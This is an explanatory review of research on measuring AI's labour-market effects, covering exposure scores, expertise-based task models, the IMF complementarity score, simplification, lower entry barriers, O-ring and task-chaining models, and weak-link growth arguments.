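Chat logs record what a platform's users do, and those users are not typical workers. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) compares Claude's conversations with US employment. Computer and mathematical occupations employ 3.4% of workers but produced 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of business conversations. Food preparation workers are 8.8% of the workforce and produced 0.7%. A larger sample of conversations from the same users would not correct this mismatch.

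Yin and Ogut rebuilt Massenkoff and McCrory's measure ten times, changing only the source of the conversations. Replacing Anthropic's consumer data with its business data reversed the sign of the estimated relationship between exposure and employment. They then divided each occupation's score by its over-representation on the platform, which is about 9 for computer occupations in the consumer data. Massenkoff and McCrory had found that occupations with more observed exposure have slightly weaker official job projections, and this adjustment cut that relationship by 45%.

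The adjustment may overcorrect. Programmers are over-represented on Claude partly because Claude is good at programming, so dividing by their over-representation removes some of the exposure the measure is meant to detect. Yin and Ogut sensibly treat the adjusted and unadjusted estimates as the two ends of a range, but this assumes that workers' choice of tasks on the platform distorts the scores in the same direction as the mix of occupations.

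### Widespread but shallow

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 5,000 American adults in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026, with a sample designed to be nationally representative. Workers gave their occupation, saw the ten most important activities that O*NET lists for it, and reported which of these they did and which they regularly used generative AI for. Because the survey includes people who do not use AI, the results give an adoption rate, meaning the share of people doing an activity who use AI for it.

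Bick and colleagues call adoption widespread but shallow. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used AI, but only one occupation in six had a rate above 70%. Two in five individual activities had adoption rates above 20%, and none exceeded 70%. People with the same job and the same tasks therefore often differ in whether they use AI, and a score for the occupation or the task does not capture this difference. Workers who used AI for one task were more likely to use it for others, which suggests that much of the effort lies in learning to use AI in the first place. If so, adoption could keep growing for years even if the models stopped improving.

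Existing exposure scores explained 5% to 53% of the differences in AI adoption between occupations, depending on the score. Clerical workers used AI less than their scores predicted, and Bick and colleagues suggest that limited technical skills and rules about private data may be why. Occupations that used AI more than predicted tended to give workers more freedom in how they worked.

Adoption by task in the survey also differed substantially from the task shares in the Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot chat logs, and all pairwise correlations among the four data sets were below 0.4. Much of the difference seems to arise because the software that classifies the chats has the text but usually not the user's job. When a lawyer asks a chatbot to tighten a clause, she is drafting a contract, but the software classifies the task as editing. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were classified as editing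 written material, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that activity. The ten most common tasks accounted for 46% to 61% of use in the chat logs and 22% in the survey.

Errors of this kind raise the scores of editors and lower those of lawyers. They most affect measures that, like Anthropic's, assign conversations to the tasks of particular occupations. Microsoft's measure should be less affected because it uses broader activities, so "editing" can count toward every occupation that involves it.

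The survey also misses tasks that AI has taken over entirely. If a firm connects Claude to its billing system and no longer needs anyone to type in invoices, no worker will report using AI for that task, but Anthropic's data will include it. This may partly explain why clerical work looks more exposed in Anthropic's measure than in the survey. For the same reason, adoption rates are a better guide to where AI helps people than to where it has replaced them.

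### What a high score means for a job

None of the formulas includes wages, prices or customer demand. They estimate how much of a bookkeeper's work AI affects, but not whether firms will want more or fewer bookkeepers. Customer service and web developer jobs are both in the US government's very high exposure group, but TechInformed reports that the Bureau expects customer service jobs to fall by 5% between 2025 and 2035 and web developer jobs to grow by nearly 4%.

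Erik Vasilauskas and Mike Horrigan found a similar split when they matched their own measure of AI-susceptible work to earlier official projections. The Upjohn Institute's *AI exposure and the future of work* reports that accountants, information security analysts and payroll clerks are all exposed, but that the first two occupations are likely to grow and the third to shrink. The old distinction between routine and non-routine work is more useful here than exposure because it comes with a prediction about which work will grow or shrink, even if that prediction no longer holds for every task.

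Projections are also a weak test of any exposure score. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) already allows for AI in its projections, so agreement with them may only show that two groups of analysts share the same expectations. Massenkoff and McCrory themselves note that past government forecasts were little better than extrapolating existing trends. Outcomes for exposed workers since 2022 are a better test, and the evidence on them is mixed.

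The other difficulty is that a task either passes or fails the halving test, and this becomes more of a problem as AI improves. The table shows a clerk who works 40 hours a week and uses a chatbot that saves the same share of time on every task.

| Time saved on every task | Hours of work left for the clerk | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | 20.4 | 0 |
| 50% | 20 | 1 |
| 95% | 2 | 1 |

The score jumps from its minimum to its maximum when she saves another 24 minutes a week, then stays there as her remaining 20 hours fall to two. In real occupations, tasks cross the threshold at different times, so average scores rise more smoothly, but they still cannot exceed one. On the 2023 ratings, 94% of computing work and 90% of office work already count as within reach, so the scale can record little further progress in the occupations where AI is advancing fastest. Observed exposure has more room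 to rise, but it too reaches its limit once people automate every task, whether the person responsible then spends two hours a week checking the results or none. Measures built for agents are meant to extend the scale by rating how much of a task a system can finish without help.

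## 2023 to 2026: what happens to the work that remains

Two jobs with the same exposure score can change in opposite ways, because the score counts the tasks that AI can affect but doesn't account for the tasks that remain. Suppose a clerk answers the telephone, posts entries, reconciles accounts and explains discrepancies, and that these tasks take one, two, six and twelve months to learn. If AI takes over the first two, the remaining tasks take nine months to learn on average. If it takes over the last two, the remaining tasks take six weeks on average. AI does half the tasks in both cases, but the firm needs a better-qualified clerk in the first case and could hire almost anyone in the second.

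### The hardest remaining task

Autor and Thompson turned this idea into a formal model in *Expertise*. Earlier task models let a firm give each task to a different person. In this one, every worker in an occupation has to do all the tasks that machines don't do. Most professionals file their own travel expenses, for example, because only the traveller knows what each receipt was for. A worker can do any task at or below her own level of expertise, but none above it. The hardest remaining task therefore determines who can enter the occupation, even if it takes up little of the working day.

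In the model, workers' expertise is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and φ is the level of an occupation's hardest task. Each occupation also includes generic tasks, such as greeting customers or boxing light goods, which anyone can do and which machines never take over. The amount of generic work is θ(1 − φ), where θ is a constant greater than one. If machines have taken over all expert tasks up to level I, then

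machines' share of the occupation's tasks = min(φ, I) / (φ + θ(1 − φ)).

The table follows an occupation whose hardest task is at 0.6, with θ set at 1.5.

| Machines do expert tasks up to level | Machines' share of the occupation's tasks | Share of all workers who qualify |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 25% | 40% |
| 0.59 | 49% | 40% |
| 0.61 | 50% | 100% |

The wage rises between the first two rows because the same people have more help from machines and nobody new can compete with them. Once machines can do the last expert task, less expert workers enter the occupation and the wage drops at once to the rate for generic work, even though the machines' share has hardly changed. An occupation that has gained from automation for decades may therefore be one automated task away from a fall in wages, and nobody could predict this from its past wages.

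In this model automation always raises total output, but it never makes everyone better off.

### Accounting clerks and inventory clerks

Accounting clerks and inventory clerks, whose pay and numbers moved in opposite directions, fit this pattern. Computers took over mostly easy tasks from accounting clerks, but they took over expert tasks from inventory clerks, such as noticing that an item's price had fallen below the government's support price.

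| | 1980 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million |
| Their hourly wage, after inflation | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million |
| Their hourly wage, after inflation | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Inventory clerks earned 9% more than accounting clerks in 1980 and 32% less in 2018. Both occupations had many routine tasks in 1980, so an index of routine work would have predicted similar futures for them.

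### Rare words as a sign of expertise

To test the model on other occupations, Autor and Thompson used the words in each task's description to infer how much expertise the task requires. Specialists develop short words for things they often discuss, such as "elasticity" among economists, and outsiders rarely meet those words. An expert word is therefore uncommon, and its subject is easy to guess when it does occur. "Pernicious" is also uncommon, but it appears in law, literature and medicine, so it is a weak sign of expertise.

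The scores come from a guide to word frequency built from 60,000 samples of texts that Americans read at school and college. For each word,

frequency index = 10 × (log₁₀U + 4),

where U is the number of uses per million words, adjusted downward if the word occurs in only a few subjects. "Color" scores 61.0 and "luminance" 30.5, which makes "luminance" about a thousand times rarer. Autor and Thompson subtract the index from 100, so that a higher number means more expertise, then average over the words in a task and over the tasks in an occupation.

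The method has obvious gaps. "Mop" is a rare word in schoolbooks, so Autor and Thompson corrected the scores with a list of 3,000 words that ten-year-olds know. Vague phrases such as "improve efficiency" in descriptions of executives' work make executives look less expert than they are. Managers are the only occupational group in which higher scores go with lower pay. Even so, the score alone accounts for 32% of the differences in average pay between occupations in 1980 and 49% in 2018, and it predicts pay among occupations whose workers have similar schooling.

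Autor and Thompson then compared the official task lists of 1977 and 2018. They converted each description into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that they could match tasks that were worded differently. File clerks stopped punching data onto cards and began entering data into computers. Proofreaders mostly lost their occupation's easier tasks, which raised the average expertise it required, while dispatchers lost difficult ones.

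The table shows what a change within a decade predicts for the same decade, across 303 occupations.

| Change in the occupation | Wage | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Average expertise rises by a tenth of a standard deviation | +1.8% | −5.1% |
| Number of tasks rises by 10% | +3.3% | +14% |

More tasks raise both pay and headcount, as any task model would predict, but more expertise raises pay and lowers headcount. An exposure score roughly measures the number of tasks at stake, so it leaves out changes in expertise, which move wages and employment in opposite directions.

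### Why pay held up in routine jobs

This helps explain why wages in routine occupations did not fall along with employment. Using GPT-4.1 to classify the tasks, Autor and Thompson found that half of all tasks in 1977 were routine, as were two-thirds of the tasks that had disappeared by 2018. They then calculated how each occupation's average expertise would have changed if the occupation had lost all its routine tasks and nothing else. Expertise would have risen in about half of the occupations and fallen in the rest. Wages rose in the first group and fell in the second, by about the same amount for a given change in expertise. Across the two groups together, there is little connection between routine work and pay.

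The result for employment is weaker. Across all occupations, the predicted gain in expertise had no detectable effect on headcount. The expected fall in headcount appears only when Autor and Thompson leave out four occupations that collapsed, including telephone operators and textile machine operators. They also had to exclude typists, mail carriers and bank tellers, because all their tasks were routine and none would have remained to score. These exclusions are reasonable for a study of what automation does to surviving work, but they mean that the framework is least useful when a machine can do nearly the whole job.

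Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possible reason why the number of accounting clerks fell. Software may have made clerks so productive that fewer were needed to do all the bookkeeping customers wanted. The model rules this out by assuming that spending on an occupation's output always rises when its price falls.

If lower demand alone explained the fall in the number of clerks, we would expect their wages to have fallen too, unless it was mainly the lower-paid who left. Suppose a firm has five clerks who post entries at $12 an hour and five who reconcile accounts at $18. Software takes over the posting, the firm needs no more bookkeeping than before, and the five posting clerks leave. The average wage rises from $15 to $18, although the remaining clerks earn the same as before. Autor and Thompson tried to separate changes in who does a job from changes in what the job pays, but their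 data were not precise enough. The evidence that expertise predicts wages is therefore stronger than the evidence on why headcounts fell.

### The IMF's complementarity score

All this depends on knowing which tasks people will keep. One way to guess is to look for features of a job that would make an employer, or society, want a person in it even if AI could do the work. *Labor Market Exposure to AI* (Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues, 2023), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, combines such features into a complementarity score. It measures exposure with the ability-based index of Felten, Raj and Seamans.

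The shielding features concern the work's social, ethical and physical setting and the level of skill it needs. Slides from the IMF use judges as an example, because AI could do much of their reading and drafting but few people would accept a machine's verdict. Clerical workers are about as exposed but have little shielding, so the IMF's *Artificial Intelligence Implications for the Future of Work* rates their risk of displacement as higher. According to the IMF (2024), no single component accounts for the differences between occupations, though skill matters a good deal for managers, professionals and technicians.

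The economists plot every occupation by its exposure and complementarity scores and divide each axis at its median. Among high-exposure occupations, those with high complementarity are more likely to gain from AI, and those with low complementarity are more likely to lose. These two groups together employ about 40% of workers worldwide and 60% in advanced economies.

Accounting for complementarity narrows the differences in exposure between countries. Within countries, Pizzinelli and colleagues found that women and highly educated workers are more exposed whether complementarity is high or low, while the best-paid workers are more often in occupations with both high exposure and high complementarity. In a presentation of the same work, Melina (2024) reported that exposure is spread across the income distribution but that potential gains rise with income. Such gains would widen inequality,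 whereas early experiments with chatbots mostly found that weaker workers gained most.

Cazzaniga, Pizzinelli and colleagues (2024), in *Exposure to Artificial Intelligence and Occupational Mobility*, found that graduates in Brazil and the United Kingdom often move from high-exposure jobs with low complementarity to high-exposure jobs with high complementarity. If AI removed many of the low-complementarity jobs, young graduates could lose a common route into the high-complementarity ones, even if those were safe.

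These protections probably won't last equally long. A rule that only a human judge may pass sentence lasts as long as legislators want it, however good AI becomes. Physical surroundings protect a worker until a machine can operate in them affordably. High stakes protect a job while AI makes more mistakes than people do, but would become a reason to hand the work over if AI made fewer. Skill is the most doubtful protection, because AI may reduce the skill a job requires. A complementarity score calculated in 2023 treats all of these as fixed features of an occupation. It also divides occupations at the median, so its categories are relative, like the US government's exposure categories.

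Shielding also preserves the need for a person but does not protect that person's pay. A hospital might always want somebody at the bedside, but it could hire someone with less training if AI supplied the medical knowledge.

### Simplification

Computers mostly took over a task or left it unchanged. Language models can also make a task easier for the person who still does it, as the assistant did for novice customer-support workers. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, call this simplification and model it alongside two more familiar channels. Augmentation makes everyone faster at a task by the same proportion, automation gives the task to a machine, and simplification lowers the skill the task requires.

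In their model, workers have five kinds of skill (manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal), and each task requires some level of each. A worker who falls short in one of them by g steps, on O*NET's scale from 1 to 7, has her productivity in that task multiplied by

exp(−0.044 × g²).

Althoff and Reichardt estimated the 0.044 from the careers of Americans in a survey that began in 1979. Because the shortfall is squared, lowering a requirement by one step helps the least skilled workers most.

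| Steps below the requirement | Productivity before | Productivity after the requirement falls by one step | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 96% | 100% | 5% |
| 2 | 84% | 96% | 14% |
| 3 | 67% | 84% | 25% |

The economic model's inputs for AI come from several language models, which were asked how far AI could speed up, automate or simplify each O*NET task if progress were slow, moderate or rapid. In the moderate case, they estimated that AI would save a quarter of working time on average and could do 22% of tasks on its own, and the most common cut in a skill requirement was one step. The economic model then calculates how people change jobs, what they learn and how prices and wages adjust.

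| Channel | Effect on the average wage | Effect on wage inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | +22% | Small |
| Automation | +8% | Small |
| Simplification | −3% | Large reduction |

The average wage rises by 28%. The ratio of the 90th-percentile wage to the 10th-percentile wage falls by 24%, or by 13% if progress is slow and 33% if it is rapid. Without simplification, inequality would rise slightly. Simplification lowers the average wage because people in this model learn by doing tasks somewhat beyond their ability, and easier tasks teach them less. Verbal skills lose the most value, while manual and mathematical skills keep much of theirs.

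Employment and pay often move in opposite directions here too. Architecture and engineering occupations gain some of the most workers and have some of the largest falls in average pay, as people who previously couldn't do the work enter them. Cleaning and building maintenance has the largest rise in pay but loses workers, some of whom have better options. Average pay for engineers can fall without any individual earning less, because many of the newcomers earned even less in their old jobs.

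The size of the wage gain is very uncertain. Althoff and Reichardt first assume that every worker adopts AI at no cost. They then use surveys of who used AI in 2024 to estimate the cost of adoption at 22% to 28% of a worker's output, with the highest costs for the people who learn most slowly. With these costs, the average wage rises by only 0.3%, though the inequality ratio still falls by 15%. Costs measured so early are probably too high for later years, but the comparison suggests that the direction of the change in inequality is more reliable than any figure for average pay.

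There is some independent evidence from US job advertisements that AI simplifies work. In a large sample, advertisements for occupations that the model expects AI to simplify more followed the same trend in their use of expert words as other advertisements until 2022. They then began to use fewer expert words, by Autor and Thompson's measure. By early 2026 the gap was 0.4 standard deviations for each standard deviation of predicted simplification. This evidence is not conclusive, because AI now helps employers write advertisements, which might also have changed the wording.

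Radiologists are a weaker test of the model. Their employment grew by 23% between 2016 and 2024, against 10% for all workers, and their wages grew somewhat less than average. The model predicts roughly this combination for the wider group of doctors and similar practitioners, but as an eventual effect of generative AI, which arrived only shortly before the period ended.

### Lower barriers to entry

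*Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2026) measures how AI changes the expertise each occupation requires, which can be compared with the occupation's exposure score. GPT-5.2 rated the expertise needed for each of 19,265 tasks from 1 (a week's training) to 5 (about five years), first without AI and then with a capable assistant. The share of tasks at level 4, which take about a year to learn, fell from 30% without AI to 8% with the assistant.

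An occupation's entry requirement R is the average training time for its tasks. AI changes it by removing some tasks altogether and by making others easier, which gives a new requirement R′. If F(x) is the share of the workforce with less expertise than x, then

supply shift = F(R) − F(R′).

If 60% of workers fall short of the requirement today and 45% would fall short with AI, the supply shift is 15 percentage points. The average shift across occupations is 11 points.

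The measure separates jobs with similar exposure scores. AI could automate about 30% of the tasks of both university teaching assistants and aerospace engineers. For teaching assistants, these tasks include marking and preparing course material, which are among the harder parts of the job, and the supply shift is close to 30 points. Engineers would hand over documentation and record keeping, so their remaining work would be harder on average, which offsets much of the help AI gives them with it. Few workers have close to an engineer's expertise anyway, so even a large cut in the expertise required would let in hardly anyone, and the supply shift for engineers is about zero.

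Hosseini and Lichtinger describe the effect on pay as a race between productivity and scarcity. To a first approximation,

change in wage = [(σ − 1) × P − N] / (σ + ε),

where P is the productivity gain from AI, N is the number of newly qualified people who enter, as a share of the occupation's current workforce, σ is the elasticity of substitution between occupations, and ε measures how strongly the supply of workers responds to the occupation's wage. Productivity raises pay and new entrants lower it.

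In their simulation, lower barriers alone reduce inequality between occupations, while productivity gains alone increase it because AI saves more time in expert jobs. The productivity effect is larger, so inequality rises when both are included. The variance of log wages, a standard measure of inequality, falls from 0.201 to 0.187 with lower barriers only, but rises to 0.253 with productivity gains only and to 0.230 with both.

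Althoff and Reichardt reach the opposite conclusion about inequality, partly because they also count pay differences within each occupation, which simplification narrows. Another reason is that they set σ to 1.57, while Hosseini and Lichtinger set it to 5. If AI raises an occupation's productivity by 20% and brings in new entrants equal to 30% of its workforce, and ε is one, the formula gives a wage rise of about 8% when σ is 5 and a fall of about 7% when it is 1.57. When σ is high, customers switch easily between occupations' services, so a more productive occupation wins a lot of extra business and can absorb the newcomers. When it is low, the newcomers mostly compete with the people already there. Althoff and Reichardt's value has better support because it is the midpoint of two published estimates, while Hosseini and Lichtinger only describe 5 as a standard value.

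Neither effect would happen quickly. Hosseini and Lichtinger also built a version in which the cost of retraining depends on where a worker starts, since a nurse can retrain as a doctor more easily than as a lawyer. In this version, AI cuts the average retraining time between occupations from 1.15 to 0.89 years. This reduces inequality between occupations by about 9% in the long run, and 80% of the reduction happens within nine years. By then AI may have changed enough to make the ratings obsolete.

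### Knowing the tasks in advance

Forecasting wages with this approach requires knowing which tasks AI will take over. Autor and Thompson studied past changes, so they could assume that computers had taken over the routine tasks. Even so, their predicted changes in expertise explained only about 8% of the variation across occupations in how much expertise requirements actually changed. There is no comparable rule for AI, so Hosseini and Lichtinger, like Althoff and Reichardt, rely on language models' ratings of what language models can do. For one occupation, economists, Althoff and Reichardt compared the ratings of current skill requirements with those of two human experts and found a correlation of 0.70. Ratings of what a task will require once AI helps with it are much harder to check.

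There is some evidence that the framework works when the tasks are known. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite a 2026 study by Klein Teeselink and Carey of job advertisements in 39 countries after the release of ChatGPT. Advertised wages rose where automation raised the expertise required for the remaining work, but not where automation lowered it.

The order in which machines take over tasks also matters. In Autor and Thompson's model, they take the easier expert tasks before the harder ones, so an occupation's wage rises for a long time before it drops. The framework allows for other orders. If AI could explain discrepancies long before it could handle an awkward customer on the telephone, the clerk's job would lose its hardest task early, and her pay might never go through the rising stage.

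A task can also move from simplification to automation. An assistant that suggests the cause of a discrepancy simplifies the task, so a novice can do an expert's work. A later version that finds the cause and posts the correction no longer needs the novice. Hosseini and Lichtinger count a task as automated when AI can do at least 80% of it, and they note that more capable AI would shift the balance from simplification to automation. The equalising effect of simplification may therefore be temporary for many tasks, and the models do not show how long it would last. Some jobs may hardly see this effect. By Althoff and Reichardt's ratings, AI could already automate all twelve of a telemarketer's tasks, which leaves little work whose value could rise.

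Finally, a firm can split the remaining tasks among different workers. Suppose AI leaves each of ten clerks with eight hours a week of difficult reconciliation and twelve hours of easy work. The firm could keep five full-time clerks who do both, at $30 an hour, for $6,000 a week. Or it could pay two experts $30 an hour for the 80 difficult hours and three other people $18 an hour for the 120 easy ones, for $4,560 a week, or 24% less. The first arrangement fits Autor and Thompson's model, in which clerks are paid more when the remaining work is harder. In the second, two people do well and three have worse jobs, even though AI automated the same tasks.

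Hosseini and Lichtinger leave out such regrouping, and Althoff and Reichardt also hold the organisation of work fixed. Whether a firm splits the job depends on what it loses when one person hands a case to another, such as the time spent explaining the case and the details that go missing. Software that keeps a full record of each case would reduce these losses, so the technology that changes which tasks remain may also weaken the reason for keeping them in one job.

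## 2025 to 2026: tasks that depend on one another

An exposure score adds up ratings of individual tasks. If AI saves a clerk five hours a week on posting entries and three on letters, the total is eight hours. That total is right only if the tasks are separable, that is, if neither the cost nor the value of one task depends on how someone does the others. If the AI posts a few entries to the wrong accounts and the clerk spends four hours tracking them down, she saves only four hours that week, though the ratings of the two tasks haven't changed.

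In standard task models, tasks can be complements in quantity, with an elasticity of substitution below one. But the firm still decides task by task whether to use a person or a machine, and a mistake in one task has no effect on the next. Recent work drops these simplifications by letting the quality of one task affect the value of the rest and accounting for the order in which people do them.

### Nine tasks automated, one left

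In 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart because a rubber seal, called an O-ring, had failed. The economist Michael Kremer borrowed the name in 1993 for a model in which the qualities of all the tasks multiply:

value = V × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ,

where V is the value of a flawless product and each q is the quality of one task, from 0 to 1. One bad task spoils the good work in all the others. Kremer used the model to explain why highly skilled people tend to work together, and why rich countries have larger firms and make more complicated products.

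*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the idea to machines. A worker divides a fixed amount of time among her tasks, so when a machine takes over some of them, she can spend more time on the others and do them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

In this example, with invented numbers, a flawless set of accounts is worth $1,000 and requires ten tasks. The clerk works 40 hours. A task done in four hours reaches a quality of 0.90, and the tenth task would reach 0.99 if she could spend all 40 hours on it.

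| | Quality of the nine tasks | Quality of the tenth | Value of the accounts | Value of 0.01 more quality in the tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk does all ten | 0.90 | 0.90 | $349 | $3.87 |
| Machine does nine, clerk spends 4 hours on the tenth | 0.95 | 0.90 | $567 | $6.30 |
| Machine does nine, clerk spends 40 hours on the tenth | 0.95 | 0.99 | $624 | $6.30 |
| Poor machine does nine, clerk spends 40 hours on the tenth | 0.80 | 0.99 | $133 | $1.34 |

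With the better machine, careful work on the tenth task is worth 63% more than before, because fewer mistakes in the other nine spoil it. If the ten tasks were separable and each contributed a tenth of the value, 0.01 more quality in the tenth would be worth $1 whoever did the other nine. Even a machine that matched the clerk's 0.90 would raise the value of the accounts to $384, because it frees her time. A machine that is slightly worse than her at each of nine tasks can still ruin the accounts, as the last row shows.

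Because task qualities multiply, adoption also comes in jumps. Suppose a job worth $100 has two tasks, each done at a quality of 0.6, and a $20 tool raises either one to 0.9. One tool raises the job's value from $36 to $54, a gain of $18, which doesn't cover its cost. Two tools raise it to $81, a gain of $45 for $40. The firm buys both or neither, so a small fall in the price could lead it to automate both tasks at once.

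Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise under partial automation, and that exposure indices overstate displacement when tasks are complements. This depends on workers doing the last remaining task better when they give it more attention, which is probably true of legal strategy but not of taking cash to the bank.

Customers also have to want more of the product, or a better one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2026 that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, asks when that 10% becomes a better job and when it just employs fewer people. Suppose a lawsuit takes 100 hours and AI does 90 of them. If the lawyers keep their remaining work at ten hours, the firm needs ten times as many lawsuits to keep them busy. If they instead spend 30 hours on strategy, it needs 3.3 times as many. Gans adds that pay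 becomes harder to predict once full automation is credible, because the worker's contribution may be worth more but the firm can also threaten to do without her.

### Checking once instead of three times

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* examines the order of the work. In its terms, an AI chain is a run of neighbouring steps that AI does without a break, after which a person checks only the last result. The short example given earlier assumed that the AI always succeeded. In the full model each step has a success rate q, and if the result is wrong the worker starts the chain again. The expected time for a chain is

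time for one attempt at the last step ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ),

where the attempt includes writing the instructions and checking the result.

The table puts bookkeeping labels on one of the paper's numerical examples, with times in minutes.

| Step | By hand | One AI attempt, with check | AI's success rate | Expected time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy out the invoices | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
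| Choose the account | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Post the entries | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If the firm decides whether to automate each step separately, the clerk copies the invoices and chooses the account by hand, and AI posts the entries, which takes 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three steps and the clerk checks only the posted entries, she needs about four attempts on average, but the expected time is only 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.30 × 0.90), or 15.6 minutes. The faster arrangement therefore has AI choose the account, a step it gets wrong 70% of the time and that the clerk does faster. An exposure index would count that step as safe from automation, so ignoring the links between tasks can understate automation as well as overstate it.

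The result relies on the demanding assumption that checking the last step reveals any earlier mistake and takes no longer than checking that step alone. A clerk who confirms that an entry has posted may not notice that it went to the wrong account. If checking the whole chain properly took more than about nine minutes per attempt, the chain would cost more than deciding step by step. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* mentions the case where longer chains take longer to check, and argues that chains would still be worthwhile if each step added less checking time than the step itself takes.

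The order of the steps matters even when the steps are identical. In another of the paper's examples, a job has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If they alternate, the fastest choice is to do everything by hand, which takes 28 minutes. If the two steps that AI does fairly well are next to each other, AI does both, one check covers them, and the total falls to 24.2 minutes. Both jobs would have the same exposure score.

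The paper therefore proposes an index of how scattered the AI-friendly steps are. When every check takes the same time and no step is quicker to do than to check, the order affects the index only through the expected number of separate runs of successful AI steps:

runs = Σqᵢ − Σqᵢ₋₁qᵢ.

Suppose an AI attempts four steps in sequence, with independent success rates of 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1. The expected number of unbroken runs of successful steps is 1.73. If the two reliable steps come first, so that the rates are 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the expected number falls to 1.09. A firm that checks the work once per run therefore needs fewer checks on average.

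To test the theory, Demirer, Horton and their co-authors combined the 2023 exposure ratings with records of what people use Claude for. They took the order of steps in office processes from a business association's descriptions, and used a language model to order the steps in O*NET occupations. Steps done by AI were next to each other far more often than chance would produce. When similar steps appeared in different jobs, they were more likely to be done by AI in the jobs where AI also did the neighbouring steps. Jobs whose exposed steps were scattered used AI for fewer of them. Neighbouring steps often resemble each other in ways the ratings miss, which could produce some of this clustering without any chaining. The comparison of similar steps in different jobs is better evidence, but the Claude records don't show whether one person handed over several steps together.

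### Sudden changes from gradual progress

A chain's success rate is the product of its steps' success rates, so it stays low until AI is good at every step and then rises quickly. The paper illustrates this with a hard step that takes 6 minutes by hand and an easy one that takes 8 minutes by hand and 4 to check. If α is the quality of AI, AI succeeds at the easy step with probability α and at the hard one with probability α¹¹.

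| Quality of AI (α) | Cheapest arrangement | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | Person does both | 14.0 |
| 0.70 | AI does the easy step, person does the hard one | 11.7 |
| 0.90 | The same | 10.4 |
| 0.95 | AI does both, person checks once | 7.4 |
| 0.99 | The same | 4.5 |

Raising α from 0.70 to 0.90 saves 1.3 minutes, and raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 saves another 3.0. The time falls smoothly throughout, but the hard step switches from the person to AI at about 0.92. A worker whose job had barely changed through several generations of AI could lose that step with the next. Over a longer period, the firm can also redraw the boundaries between jobs, and better AI could make jobs broader or narrower.

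### Weak links in the whole economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply similar reasoning to economic growth. Their economy has many tasks, some done by people and some by machines, and total output is

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ below one.

Yᵢ is the output of one task, adjusted for its importance, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Output can never exceed that of the scarcest task, which they call a weak link. If σ is one half, the formula reduces to

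1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + … + 1/Yₙ,

and each task's share of costs equals its share of this sum. This is why unlimited software, with its 2% share, would add only about 2% to US output: its term would vanish, the sum would fall to 98% of its old value, and output would rise by a factor of 1/0.98.

The result depends heavily on σ. The table uses the general formula from the first section, (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)), where s is the share of costs that becomes unlimited.

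| Share of costs | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 0.9 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | +2% | +8% | +20% | No limit |
| 20% | +25% | 2.4 times | 7.5 times | No limit |
| 50% | 2 times | 16 times | 512 times | No limit |

The last column assumes an elasticity of one, as the 2003 routine model did. Economists often make this assumption because it keeps the algebra simple. Under it, a million times as much software would raise output by 32%, and output would have no ceiling as software kept increasing. Predictions of very rapid growth from automating only part of the economy require an elasticity of one or close to it. Predictions that AI will automate everything, including research, don't require it, because no unautomated task would remain to limit output.

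Jones and Tonetti support a lower value partly with a 2025 study by Young, who estimated the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.4 to 0.5. This is not quite the same quantity, because firms can also respond to cheaper machines by automating more tasks, but it makes a value of one less plausible.

The 2% figure is still a low estimate of how much AI programmers could add to the economy. It leaves out the people who now write software, who could move to other work. If every task used only labour and these people spread evenly across the remaining tasks, the gain would be about 4%. The estimate is also based on a fixed set of tasks that software does, although much new software is written to take over tasks from people.

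Jones and Tonetti's history suggests that this second omission matters more. They estimate that productivity growth in US private business from 1950 to 2023 would have been 87% lower if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950. Switching a task to a machine brings little gain at first, because firms switch when the costs are about equal. The gain comes later, as the machine improves at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people do. They used ChatGPT's answers to date the automation of each task, which they call a heroic measurement.

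If AI continues this pattern, they project that growth will reach only 2.5% a year by 2075. Growth becomes explosive only once AI has automated the last weak links. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to how seriously each side takes these bottlenecks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that weak links may slow the benefits of AI but speed up its dangers, because damage to a single link, such as the financial system, can cause great harm.

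### A company that runs on its own agents

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026), Anthropic's study of its own workforce, reports that by August the agents employees directed interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Output per person rose in coding, sales and contract processing, and human attention became the limit on what the agents could produce.

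Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, reports the study's finding that agents spent 80% of the time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. At that rate, an agent would work for 20 minutes of a 100-minute session. Doubling the agent's speed would shorten the session to 90 minutes, while halving the person's response time would shorten it to 60. But an idle agent costs very little. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

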